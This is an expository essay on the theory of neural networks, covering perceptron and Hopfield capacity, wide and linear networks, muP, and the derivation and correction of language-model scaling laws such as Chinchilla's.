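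A rough count shows why there is a jump. With 1,000 weights and 1,000 examples, a student with ten wrong weights misjudges about 6% of inputs, so its chance of fitting all the examples is about 2 in 10²⁹. There are only about 3 × 10²³ such students, so most likely none of them fits. A student with 250 wrong weights misjudges a third of inputs and is even less likely to fit, but there are so many of these students that more than 10⁶⁶ of them should fit. The examples therefore eliminate the students close to the teacher first. Once more examples eliminate the distant ones too, only the teacher's weights are left, and a student that fits the examples goes from making many errors to making none. Bialek describes learning in general as a similar competition between fitting the data and the number of models available.

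The count gives a jump at 1.448 examples per weight, which is too high because it comes from averaging the number of remaining students. Averaging the logarithm of that number with the replica method gives 1.245. In 2019 Jean Barbier and colleagues proved the replica formula for a broad class of learning problems that includes this one, so the result for the perceptron no longer relies on the replica method.

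### The case for calling these networks understood

In 1994, Steffan and Kühn wrote that physicists considered the Hopfield model well understood, even as they reopened the question of its exact capacity. The claim has a good basis, because three equations replace the 499,500 couplings in a network of 1,000 neurons. Apart from the unproved replica step, these equations follow from the storage rule and the distribution of the patterns. Researchers can use them to predict the effects of noise or additional patterns, and the competition between pull and crosstalk makes the results easy to grasp. The theory also shows that recall fails at a load near 0.14 because two solutions meet, whereas a simulation could have located the failure but would not have shown this reason for it.

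The theory does not depend on what the patterns represent. A network that stores 100 random patterns has the same capacity and error rate as one that stores 100 others, and nobody can tell from m, q and r which patterns either one stores. This matters little for a particular Hopfield network, because its designer has the list of patterns. A hundred patterns of 1,000 signs each take up 100,000 bits and determine all 499,500 couplings. The network therefore has a description much shorter than the table of its couplings, unlike a random spin glass, and each recall state has a known meaning. But the short description and the known meanings are available because someone used a formula to set the weights from a list of patterns, and training does not supply such a list.

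### Patterns that are not random

Hopfield gave two reasons for using random patterns. Random patterns represent our ignorance of the real ones, and a nervous system that prepared signals for efficient storage would make them look random anyway. The second reason is plausible, but it implies that interpreting the world happens while the signals are being prepared, which the theory doesn't describe.

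He also tested what happens when two memories resemble each other. In a network of 100 neurons storing eight patterns, two patterns that differed in 30 places usually both remained stable. When they differed in 20 places, their minima had usually shifted, and when they differed in ten, the minima often merged.

A shared bias does more damage. Suppose that each neuron fires in 75% of the patterns. Any two patterns then have an average overlap of 0.25, and the crosstalk no longer averages out to zero. Its mean is (p − 1)/8 in the direction of firing, while the signal that keeps a silent neuron silent has a strength of 1. The two are equal at nine patterns, however many neurons the network has, so the capacity of 0.138N is lost.

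The same reasoning suggests fixing this by subtracting the average activity before multiplying the states. Steffan and Kühn studied a rule of this kind for patterns in which only 10% of the neurons fire. The theory gives a capacity of 0.483 patterns per neuron, or 0.495 with one step of Parisi's scheme, though each pattern contains less information than an unbiased one. Simulations gave 0.585. This gap between theory and simulation is much larger than for unbiased patterns, although the researchers evaluated these simulations by the method that Stiefvater and colleagues criticise.

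According to *Inertial Asynchronous Computation* (2026), correlations lower the capacity of the ordinary network, while networks with a stronger nonlinearity can store exponentially many random patterns. *Dense Associative Memory in a Nonlinear Optical Hopfield Neural Network* (2025) found in simulations and measurements that the network still fails at a distinct transition, which shifts with the average correlation. The capacity was up to 49 times as large when the neurons interacted in groups of four instead of pairs.

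*A mathematical analysis of hierarchical Hopfield models* (2026) gives the patterns an internal structure, with concepts composed of strokes, and proves that the network can retrieve them. The hierarchy alone does not seem to improve how capacity grows with N. Even Hopfield's original rule remains an open subject after more than forty years, and *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (2026) studies it again.

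Theorists have studied perceptrons whose inputs have structure. In 2018 SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky replaced each random point with a set of points, such as all the views of one object. The number of objects that a perceptron can sort then depends mainly on the effective radius and dimension of these sets, which researchers can measure in real data. In 2020 Sebastian Goldt and colleagues generated inputs with many coordinates from a few hidden variables, which also determined the labels. Two networks trained separately on such data agreed on inputs of the same kind but not on purely random ones. The same happened with images of handwritten digits but not in the usual teacher–student model, which uses purely random inputs and so misses this feature of learning from real data.

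These results weaken the objection that the theory applies only to random data, since a few order parameters can also describe some kinds of structure. But in each case the theorist specified the structure in advance. In Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (2024), Bialek asks about today's networks, "what's the order parameter, and what is it that's emerged?" In a Hopfield network, the order parameter is the overlap with a stored pattern, which physicists could define because they had stored the patterns themselves.

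## Wide and linear networks: the programme for a mechanics of deep learning

A perceptron has one layer of weights, while a deep network passes its input through several, and training changes all the weights together. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, a number for how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. The learning rate sets the size of these moves. Training is hard to analyse because the effect of changing a weight depends on the weights in the other layers. The equations for training become solvable when the neurons only compute weighted sums, or when each layer contains infinitely many neurons.

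### Two weights in a row

The smallest deep network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Let u be the product ab, and suppose the correct factor is s. With the loss ½(s − u)² and very small steps, gradient descent gives

da/dt = b(s − u) and db/dt = a(s − u).

Both a² and b² then change at the rate 2u(s − u), so the difference between them stays constant, and weights that start equal remain equal. In that case

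du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is small it grows slowly, because each weight's rate of change is proportional to the other weight. Starting from 0.001, the product u reaches half its target s at t = log(s/0.001 − 1)/(2s), which is 1.04 for s = 4 and 3.45 for s = 1. The rise is also abrupt, and for s = 4, u climbs from 10% to 90% of the target between t = 0.76 and t = 1.31. When the pair of weights with s = 4 is halfway to its target, a second pair in the network with s = 1 has covered less than 1% of its own distance.

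A single weight obeys du/dt = s − u instead, and reaches half its target at about t = 0.69, however large the target is. The strong-first order therefore comes from multiplying two layers. A smaller starting value makes this order more pronounced. From u = 0.000001, the halfway points are 1.90 and 6.91.

In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that learning in large linear networks can be described by independent equations of this kind, if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the initial weights are suitably aligned with the task. Each equation describes one feature, which is a pattern across the inputs that goes with a pattern across the outputs. The value of s measures how strongly the two patterns are linked in the training data. If a network has to learn the properties of animals, a strong feature might separate birds from fish, and a weak one might separate canaries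 from robins. The network would learn the difference between birds and fish first, and rather suddenly.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a review by fourteen theorists, reports that nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones. The quantity a² − b² stays constant because of a symmetry, since doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. Many nonlinear networks have similar symmetries, and therefore similar conserved quantities. But a linear network of any depth computes only weighted sums of its inputs, which a single layer could do as well, so it is a poor model of what a useful network learns, even though it is a good model of how learning proceeds.

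### Infinitely many neurons

Theorists can keep the nonlinearity if they make the network very wide. Take a network with one hidden layer, a layer between input and output, of N neurons. Its output is

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ wᵢ σ(vᵢ·x),

where vᵢ stands for the weights into neuron i, wᵢ is the weight out of it, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Before training, the programmer draws all the weights at random. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, treats these draws much as a physicist treats microstates. He defines a partition function by averaging over the initial weights, and its derivatives give the average output and the correlations between outputs for different inputs.

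The calculation is easy because the neurons, like the particles of an ideal gas, are alike and independent. The output is a sum of N independent terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a bell curve as N grows. Suppose every term is +1 or −1 with equal probability, like a magnet without an external field. The average fourth power of the output is then 3 − 2/N, compared with 3 for an exact bell curve of the same variance. With a hundred neurons, the difference is below 1%. Describing the outputs for several inputs also requires their correlations. If σ gives only the sign of its input and the weights vᵢ come from a bell curve, the correlation between the outputs for two inputs at an angle θ is 1 − 2θ/π. Radford Neal found this Gaussian limit in the 1990s for a single hidden layer, and later researchers extended it to most common types of deep network.

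Training is harder to follow. Leaving out a constant that contains the learning rate, gradient descent on the squared error changes the output for an input x by

df(x)/dt = Σ (y′ − f(x′)) Θ(x, x′),

where the sum runs over the training examples x′ with correct answers y′. The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel:

Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θ)(∂f(x′)/∂θ),

summed over all the weights θ. It determines how much correcting the answer to x′ changes the answer to x. In an ordinary network it depends on every weight and changes during training. In the limit of infinite width it is the same for every random draw, by the law of large numbers, and it stays fixed from start to finish.

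With Θ fixed, the equation is linear and has an exact solution. If X stands for all the training inputs and Y for their correct answers, the prediction after long training, averaged over the random draws, is

f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y.

For a single training example, the network's prediction at x is y′Θ(x, x′)/Θ(x′, x′). If Θ(x, x′) is half of Θ(x′, x′), the prediction is half of y′. In general, every prediction is a weighted sum of the training answers, and a theorist can calculate the weights before training begins. This gives a closed-form expression for the network's answer to a particular input, which Parisi's formula could not give for a particular spin.

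### Why the features stop changing

With this solution, however, the hidden neurons learn nothing. In a network with 10,000 hidden neurons and weights of about 1, the terms in the sum mostly cancel at the start, so dividing by √N = 100 keeps the output near 1. Training moves all the weights in helpful directions, so their effects add up, and each weight needs to move by only about 0.01 to change the output by 1. With more neurons each weight moves even less, and in the limit of infinite width the hidden neurons respond to every input exactly as they did before training. Researchers call this lazy training.

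The two-weight network also becomes lazy if we start both weights at 10 and subtract their initial product, 100, from the output. To learn s = 4, the weights then only have to rise to 10.2. The outputs for targets 4 and 1 now get halfway to their targets at almost the same time, near t = 0.0034, so the order in which features are learned also disappears.

Halverson tells his students that they should complain that the lazy limit "cannot be the crux of deep learning." Simon and colleagues report that the limit often overestimates how many examples a network needs. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that adapts a language model to a special task, is nearly lazy, so the limit does describe some practical cases.

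The remedy is to divide the output by N instead of √N. With 10,000 neurons, each weight then has to move by about 1, as much as its initial size, to change the output by 1. An infinitely wide network scaled this way starts with an output of zero, but its features change as it learns. The scale of the output also affects feature learning at finite width. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues trained a student network to imitate a teacher with three neurons, and Simon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 neurons in the student. When the student's output was multiplied by a small factor, its neurons' weights grew and turned towards the teacher's directions. With a large factor, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

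### Learning rates that carry over

In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the corresponding rule for deep networks, the maximal update parametrisation, or muP. They wrote the learning rate and the sizes of the initial weights as constants times powers of the width, and asked which powers keep training from exploding or stalling as the width grows. The acceptable choices either freeze the features or let them change, and muP is the choice that lets them change.

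Its strongest practical test concerns learning rates. In 2022 Yang and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, at several widths. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate fell as the networks became wider. Under muP it stayed nearly constant. An engineer can therefore find a good learning rate on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and use it on a wide one.

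This counts for a lot, since the theorists were predicting the behaviour of networks whose equations they cannot solve, and the prediction could have failed. But the theory only gives a reason for the best learning rate to settle as the width grows. It doesn't give the rate's value or the width at which it settles. If the rate settled only at a billion neurons per layer, the result would be useless. Simon and colleagues also point out that the width of practical networks is far smaller than the size of their training sets, so it isn't obvious that a theory of infinite width at a fixed amount of data should apply. Later studies suggest that a few statistics of the network stabilise quickly and largely determine the best rate, but this is only a partial explanation. Physicists are in a similar position with the magnetisation exponent of the cubic Ising model.

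How to scale depth is less settled than how to scale width. In networks that add each layer's contribution to a running total, theorists can divide the contributions by the number of layers or by its square root. The two choices lead to different limits, and transformers trained under them reach different solutions. It is not yet clear which limit matters more.

### Sparse interactions

Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, explains the success of physics by counting couplings. If any group among 100 spins could have its own interaction, a theory would need about 2¹⁰⁰ couplings, and physicists would have to do nearly every possible experiment to measure them. If only pairs interact, the theory needs 4,950 couplings. If only neighbours on a square grid interact, it needs about 200, and if the interaction is the same everywhere, it needs just one, the J of the Ising model.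 Roberts calls this sparsity. A useful theory has far fewer parameters than the experiments it covers.

He thinks the weights are the wrong variables for describing a network. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, about 700 gigabytes, and someone given the file could do little except run the model. He proposes instead to describe how the outputs for different inputs are correlated over all random initial weights. For 20 inputs, a general description takes about a million numbers, but an infinitely wide network takes 210, one for each input and one for each pair. The corrections for finite width come in powers of 1/N, and higher powers involve larger groups of inputs, much as later terms in the virial expansion for a gas involve larger groups of molecules.

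These corrections grow with the number of layers L, so their size depends on L/N. This ratio is 0.01 for 10 layers of 1,000 neurons and 1 for 100 layers of 100 neurons. Roberts concludes that L/N should be small, because otherwise networks with different initial weights behave too differently, but not zero, because at zero they learn no features.

That last claim holds only for the scaling Roberts uses, since under muP even infinitely wide networks learn features. This matters for what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the widespread but unproved belief that a real network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one. They say the hypothesis would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that nothing else could provide. Because muP allows feature learning even in infinitely wide networks, feature learning is not such a benefit, though it looks like one in Roberts's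 calculation.

Roberts is optimistic because no learning method beats any other when averaged over all conceivable tasks, so a network that succeeds on real tasks must be exploiting some structure in them. He is right, but that structure may be too complex for anyone to grasp. Much of what a language model learns may be a long list of separate facts about words, people and places. His sparse description can also be large. For a million inputs, it contains about 500 billion pairs of inputs, more than the number of weights in GPT-3. It also describes networks with random weights, whereas the weights of a trained network are far from random.

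### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues predict a theory that they call learning mechanics. Their evidence includes infinite limits, solvable cases such as linear networks, and the success of muP with hyperparameters (the settings, like the learning rate, that engineers choose before training). They also cite behaviours that very different networks share and simple laws found by measurement, the best known of which relate a model's loss to its size and training data.

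Another law concerns the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. When engineers use the whole training set for every step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and then stays there. On a parabola with curvature λ, each step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If η is 0.1 and λ is 21, the factor is −1.1, so the weight overshoots the bottom by more each time. The overshoot grows whenever λ is above 20, which is 2/η. In a real network the loss is not a parabola, and the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back to this boundary. Theorists can therefore explain why the sharpness stops rising, but they have no quantitative explanation of why it rises in realistic networks.

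The seven demands that Simon and colleagues make of a theory are strict. It should be

- fundamental, starting from the basic description of training;
- mathematical, with unambiguous quantitative statements;
- predictive, so that simple experiments can check it;
- comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights in one picture;
- intuitive, preferring simple insight to technical complexity;
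- useful to engineers and to people working on safety;
- humble, or explicit about what it cannot describe.

Four of these are nearly the same as tests used in this report: derivation, new questions, graspability and limits. They touch on compactness when they remark that a map as large as the world would be of little use. Usefulness is a separate matter, because an engineer can carry over a learning rate without following any of the derivation.

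Ganguli (2026) describes success differently in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*. He returns to the benchmark from Feynman that he and Gao used in 2015, and proposes a hierarchy of approximations for AI systems, each trading accuracy for simplicity. Understanding a system would mean being able to move up and down this hierarchy and knowing which parts of the network matter for which aspects of its behaviour. Physicists do this with magnets when they go from mean-field theory to the renormalisation group. The solved networks do not form such a hierarchy yet. Linear networks have realistic interactions between layers but compute trivial functions, while lazy networks compute interesting functions but learn in a trivial way. Simon and colleagues admit that nobody has a general framework combining the strengths of both.

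Approximate reasoning can also be easy to grasp but not secure. Ganguli explains intuitively why training rarely gets stuck at a poor solution. A network would get stuck only at a point where the loss rises in every direction, and with a billion weights this is extremely unlikely unless the loss is already low. If the directions behaved like independent coin tosses, the chance would be one in 2¹⁰⁰ with only a hundred weights. But Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, warn that early arguments of this kind relied on assumptions from spin glasses, including independence, that remain unverified for practical networks.

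### Answers to sceptics

Sceptics say that decades of work would have produced a theory if there were one. Simon and colleagues answer that the successful networks are recent, that many more people now study them, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. This shows only that the failure so far is weak evidence that no theory exists. They answer the objection that language models are too complicated by saying that theories of small pieces, such as muP, are already useful. That is true, but a collection of such theories would not meet their own demand for a single picture.

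Another objection is that the behaviour people care about is too high-level for such a theory. In reply, they compare their mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its personality and goals to psychology, and they expect to need all three. They also accept that a theory of learning needs a theory of data. This seems the most serious difficulty, because the solved cases either depend on simple assumptions about the data or take the whole training set as input. Physicists could describe a magnet's couplings with one number, but nobody has a comparably short description of photographs or English prose.

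Finally, AI systems might understand themselves before people do. Simon and colleagues think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and say that human oversight would in any case need a theory that people can follow. Their forecast is open to doubt. Halverson recounts that in May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, and that nine mathematicians then digested and checked the counterexample. The point about oversight is stronger, since it would hold even if a machine found the theory first.

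Not every physicist in the field expects such a theory. Halverson (2024), in *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning*, considered it possible that sociology is a better analogy than physics and that a precise theory will never come. He guessed that detailed theory would be useful in some areas of machine learning but not in others.

### Do different networks learn the same thing?

A theory would be easier to find if the details of a network mattered as little as those of a magnet do near its transition. Some evidence suggests this may be true. Researchers have found similarities between the representations (the patterns of activity that inputs produce) of networks with different initial weights, architectures and training data. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that the better language models perform, the more their representations resemble those of vision models. They suggested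 that networks are converging on a common, "Platonic" representation of the world.

How similar two representations are depends on the measure used. Suppose one network places its responses to a cat, a dog, a car and a lorry at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1, 2.5 and 3.5. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so a measure based on neighbours gives perfect agreement. A measure based on distances does not, because the gap between dog and car is nine times the gap between cat and dog in the first network and one and a half times in the second. According to Simon and colleagues, Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed in 2026 that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure. The review's list of open questions for the field includes which measure is right and how wide a range of networks converges.

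Evidence from outputs avoids part of this problem. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, and in 2024 Zhang and colleagues found that models with quite different architectures produced nearly identical images from the same noise. The models therefore compute nearly the same thing, though possibly in different ways. This still falls short of what the renormalisation group does for magnets, because theorists have derived the convergence only for simplified cases, including linear networks. Roberts describes a closer parallel, in which the statistics of networks with different functions σ become alike from layer to layer, so that only a few properties of σ matter. However, his calculation starts from random weights.

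### Idealised and realistic networks on the five tests

| Test | Linear networks | Infinitely wide, lazy networks | Realistic trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | Yes, one equation per feature | Short formula, but it needs the whole training set | Only for some overall quantities |
| Derived | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Answers new questions | Yes, about other targets and starting weights | Yes, about other inputs and training sets | Some, mainly about width and training settings |
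| Graspable | Yes | Mostly | Only for those quantities |
| States its limits | Yes | Yes, with corrections in 1/N | Rarely |

The lazy network is a little hard to grasp. The idea of weighting the training answers by similarity is simple, but hardly anyone could foresee the effect of inverting a table with a million rows. Infinitely wide networks under muP are closer to real networks than lazy ones are, but they have no comparable closed form, and theorists usually have to track how the whole population of neurons changes.

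For realistic networks, the derived results concern training and averages. They let us predict how the best learning rate will change when a transformer doubles in width, but not explain why a particular network classifies a particular photograph as a cat. Simon and colleagues suggest that anyone who doubts the difficulty should try to write a function that tells dogs from cats by their pixels. They expect a mechanics of learning to be too low-level to answer questions of meaning by itself, and look to mechanistic interpretability, the search for the internal features and computations behind a trained network's behaviour, for help.

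## Scaling laws of language models: compact formulas without a derivation

A language model is a network that reads a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −log p, where log is the natural logarithm and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a loss of 1.94 is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Language models can have billions of weights or more, but the loss after training depends mainly on the number of weights, the amount of training text and the amount of computation. The formulas for this dependence are called scaling laws. Engineers use them to plan expensive training runs, and theorists have tried to derive them, so far with limited success.

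### Two formulas for the loss

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. When there was enough text, the loss was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of weights. This is a power law, so every doubling of N multiplies the loss by the same factor, here 0.95. The loss also followed power laws in the amount of text, with exponent −0.095, and in computation, with exponent −0.050. The shape of the network mattered much less. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

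Because such details mattered so little, Kaplan and colleagues suggested that their formulas might be analogous to the ideal gas law. They hoped someone would find a theory that explained the formulas, as statistical mechanics explains thermodynamics. They admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws.

Kaplan and colleagues' formulas implied that a tenfold increase in computation should go toward training a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which engineers lower gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run and measured the losses for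 smaller amounts of text partway through, before the learning rate had come down. This made training on less text look worse than it is.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion on the computing budget of Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens. They spent about the same budget on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and Chinchilla did better on most tasks. They also fitted the formula

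loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can always tell how a sentence will continue. The second term is the cost of having too few weights, and the third is the cost of too little training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla they give 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, and for Gopher 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99. According to the formula, then, Gopher lost more from its shortage of text than it gained from its size.

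### What the replication corrected

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of these training runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published graph, and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. In the original fit, the program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also made the data term about 13% too large for a typical run, and the stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

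With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. The total barely changes, but the data term is less than half its previous value, which changes the recommended balance between model size and training text. Computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so on a fixed computing budget a model that is 1% larger must train on 1% less text. The size term then falls by α per cent and the data term rises by β per cent. The best split is where these changes cancel, so that α times the size term equals β times the data term. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which imply that it should have been smaller and trained on more text. The corrected constants give about 0.028 for both, which implies that its split was close to optimal.

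The published formula therefore gave about 70 tokens per weight. The corrected formula gives about 20, which agrees with Chinchilla and with the two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this ratio depends on computation only through the difference between α and β. With the corrected exponents that difference is small, so a thousand times more computation lowers the ratio by only 16%. The rule minimises the loss for a given training budget and does not include the cost of using the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers train some small models on far more text than this ratio implies, because small models are cheaper to run.

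The faulty constants could also make the best model size seem to depend more on the training text than it does. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) observed that, for Gopher's budget, the published formula gave a best size of 40 billion weights, while another of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods gave 73 billion for a different collection of web text, C4. Most of this difference probably came from the fitting error, since the corrected formula gives about 72 billion weights for the original text.

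### Which exponent a theory should predict

Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.076 for model size, and Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.34. Much of this difference comes from the constant E, which Kaplan and colleagues left out. With unlimited text, Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula gives a loss of 2.46 for a hundred million weights and 2.04 for a billion. Fitting a power law without E to these two values gives an exponent of 0.08, close to Kaplan and colleagues' result. Between one and ten billion weights, the same procedure gives 0.04. The two formulas can therefore agree over the measured range and disagree beyond it, so a theorist who wants to explain the exponent first has to say whether to subtract E from the loss.

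Hoffmann and colleagues gave a partial derivation of their formula. The loss is always the sum of three parts: the loss of a perfect predictor, the extra loss of the best possible network with N weights, and the loss added because training did not find that network. For a given type of network and text, the second part depends only on N. They assumed that the third depends only on D. They had only rough guides to the exponents, such as a result for two-layer networks that suggests 1/2 for model size. Both fitted exponents are well below 1/2.

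### Attempts at a derivation

In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed an explanation of the exponent based on the dimension of the data. They assumed that the inputs, despite their many coordinates, vary in only d independent ways, and that the network approximates a smooth function on this d-dimensional space. If its N weights divide the space into about N cells, each cell has a width proportional to N^(−1/d). A straight-line approximation inside a cell has an error proportional to the square of the width, and the excess loss is proportional to the square of the error, so the exponent is 4/d. This explains why scaling is slow, since for d = 40 doubling the network removes only 7% of the excess loss. Text would need about 12 dimensions to match the fitted exponent of 0.34 and about 53 to match 0.076, so the test depends on which fit one accepts.

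A second approach uses the kernel of a lazy network, the function that determines how much correcting the network's answer to one input changes its answer to another. Such a network has fixed features of very different strengths, and in the simplest case D examples are enough to learn roughly the D strongest. If the k-th feature accounts for a share of the task proportional to k^(−(1+a)), the features not yet learned contribute an excess loss proportional to D^(−a). A theorist can calculate a by measuring the kernel and the task. These calculations are accurate for lazy networks, but language models learn new features during training, so their exponents can be quite different.

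In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues replaced features with skills, which they called quanta. They assumed that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most useful skills first, and that the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)). If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the excess loss is proportional to N^(−a). If learning a skill also takes a fixed number of relevant examples, rare skills need more text, and the exponent for data is a/(1 + a). One can therefore check the two exponents against each other without knowing a. For a size exponent of 0.34, the data exponent should be 0.25, not far from the published 0.28. But for the corrected size exponent of 0.348, it should be 0.26, whereas Besiroglu and colleagues found 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02. At least one assumption in this simple version seems to be wrong. The theory also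 doesn't derive a, which someone would have to measure by counting skills in real text.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, came closer to a prediction from measured quantities. Their argument has three steps:

1. Tokens that stand near each other are correlated. In children's stories, for example, "once" makes "time" more likely three tokens later. The strongest correlation at distance n falls as n^(−β), where this β has nothing to do with Hoffmann and colleagues' β. In a text of D tokens, chance variation in the counts is proportional to 1/√D, so correlations are detectable only up to a distance proportional to D^(1/2β).
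2. The more of the preceding text a reader knows, the less uncertain the next token is. This uncertainty falls as n^(−γ) when the reader knows n tokens.
3. If the network quickly learns to use everything within the detectable distance, the distance itself limits the loss, which then falls as D^(−γ/2β).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the measured values are γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. Doubling the usable distance then takes 3.4 times as much text and lowers the loss by 20%, so the predicted exponent relating loss to the amount of text is 0.185. For Wikipedia articles it is 0.141. The loss curves of trained transformers agree with both values within the estimated errors. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length depends on the amount of text. After rescaling, the curves for different context lengths nearly coincide, much as the data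 for Guggenheim's eight fluids did.

This is a real derivation, but several of its premises still need support. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the third step to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, and they justify it for transformers by experiment. They estimated γ from the losses of trained models, because counting long sequences directly would take far too much text. Different types of model gave consistent values, so γ is probably a property of the text. They fitted γ without subtracting a floor, so their exponents are not directly comparable with Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.28. The usable distance in their experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while current models can take in more than a hundred thousand. In the Wikipedia articles, the correlations fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent should change once there is enough text to use longer distances.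 The theory also does not cover the exponent for model size.

Scaling laws may not require power laws in the text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found them in transformers trained on random walks over graphs, where the data have no explicit power-law structure. In transformers trained on increasingly simplified versions of natural language, the exponents shifted steadily. The exponents therefore depend on the data, but the curve may be a power law for more than one reason.

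In April 2026, Simon and colleagues counted Cagnetta and colleagues' result as recent progress, but wrote that no framework could robustly predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings. Huang and Deng, in a review for a 2027 journal issue, also describe the mechanism as still under investigation. This caution seems right, since the best derivation so far covers one of the two exponents for small models trained on two collections of text.

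### Boyle's law before kinetic theory

Boyle's law states that the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume. When Robert Boyle published it in 1662, it was only a fit to measurements, and Bernoulli derived it more than seventy years later. In the meantime people could use the law to predict what a pump would do and to explain a particular rise in pressure by the smaller volume, but they could not explain why the law held, and they could find out where it failed only by experiment.

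An engineer with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is in much the same position. She can explain that Chinchilla beat Gopher because Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. She can also see without calculation that adding weights will help less and less if the amount of text stays the same. The formula condenses more than 400 training runs into five constants. Queloz and Beckmann would probably count this as some understanding of how the loss behaves. Beisbart would ask for a premise that scientists can recognise as explanatory, and there is none for the values of the exponents.

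The comparison with the gas law makes the scaling laws look better than they are, however. Boyle's exponent is 1 for air and other thin gases, and such a simple number suggests a simple mechanism, like the one Bernoulli found. An exponent of 0.35 doesn't suggest one. The gas law also contains the same constant k for every gas, while Kaplan and colleagues point out that the scale constants in their laws depend on how text is split into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is more like the Redlich–Kwong equation, whose constants come from measurements on each gas.

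Scaling laws show some signs of universality. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to models that refine many tokens together instead of writing them one after another. For these models, too, the best size and the best amount of text grow at the same rate, though the best amount of text is 2.2 to 6.7 times larger for the same computation. This resembles magnets that share an exponent but have different transition temperatures. However, equal growth shows only that α and β are equal within each type of model. Their common value could still differ between types.

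The lack of a derivation matters most when engineers extrapolate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula fits their full dataset well, but that its predictions get worse the further the test runs exceed the fitted runs in computation. Physicists can estimate the gas law's error from the forces between molecules, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate the error of the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues did find one limit by comparing their formulas. The law for computation eventually predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows, so at least one of them must fail by that point. They estimated that this happens at about a trillion weights and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

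### What the loss leaves out

Even an exact formula for the loss would not be enough to work out what a model can do. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 1% to 99%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.01. Although the model has learned arithmetic, its average loss falls by less than 0.0005, which is too little to notice in a fit. Kaplan and colleagues expected something like this, and compared the loss with the steady growth of an economy, from which nobody could work out which technologies had produced it.

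If Michaud and colleagues are right about skills, the loss curve is smooth because it averages over many small jumps. This would explain why we can predict the loss but not when a particular ability will appear. To make forecasts this way, however, someone would need a list of the skills and their frequencies.

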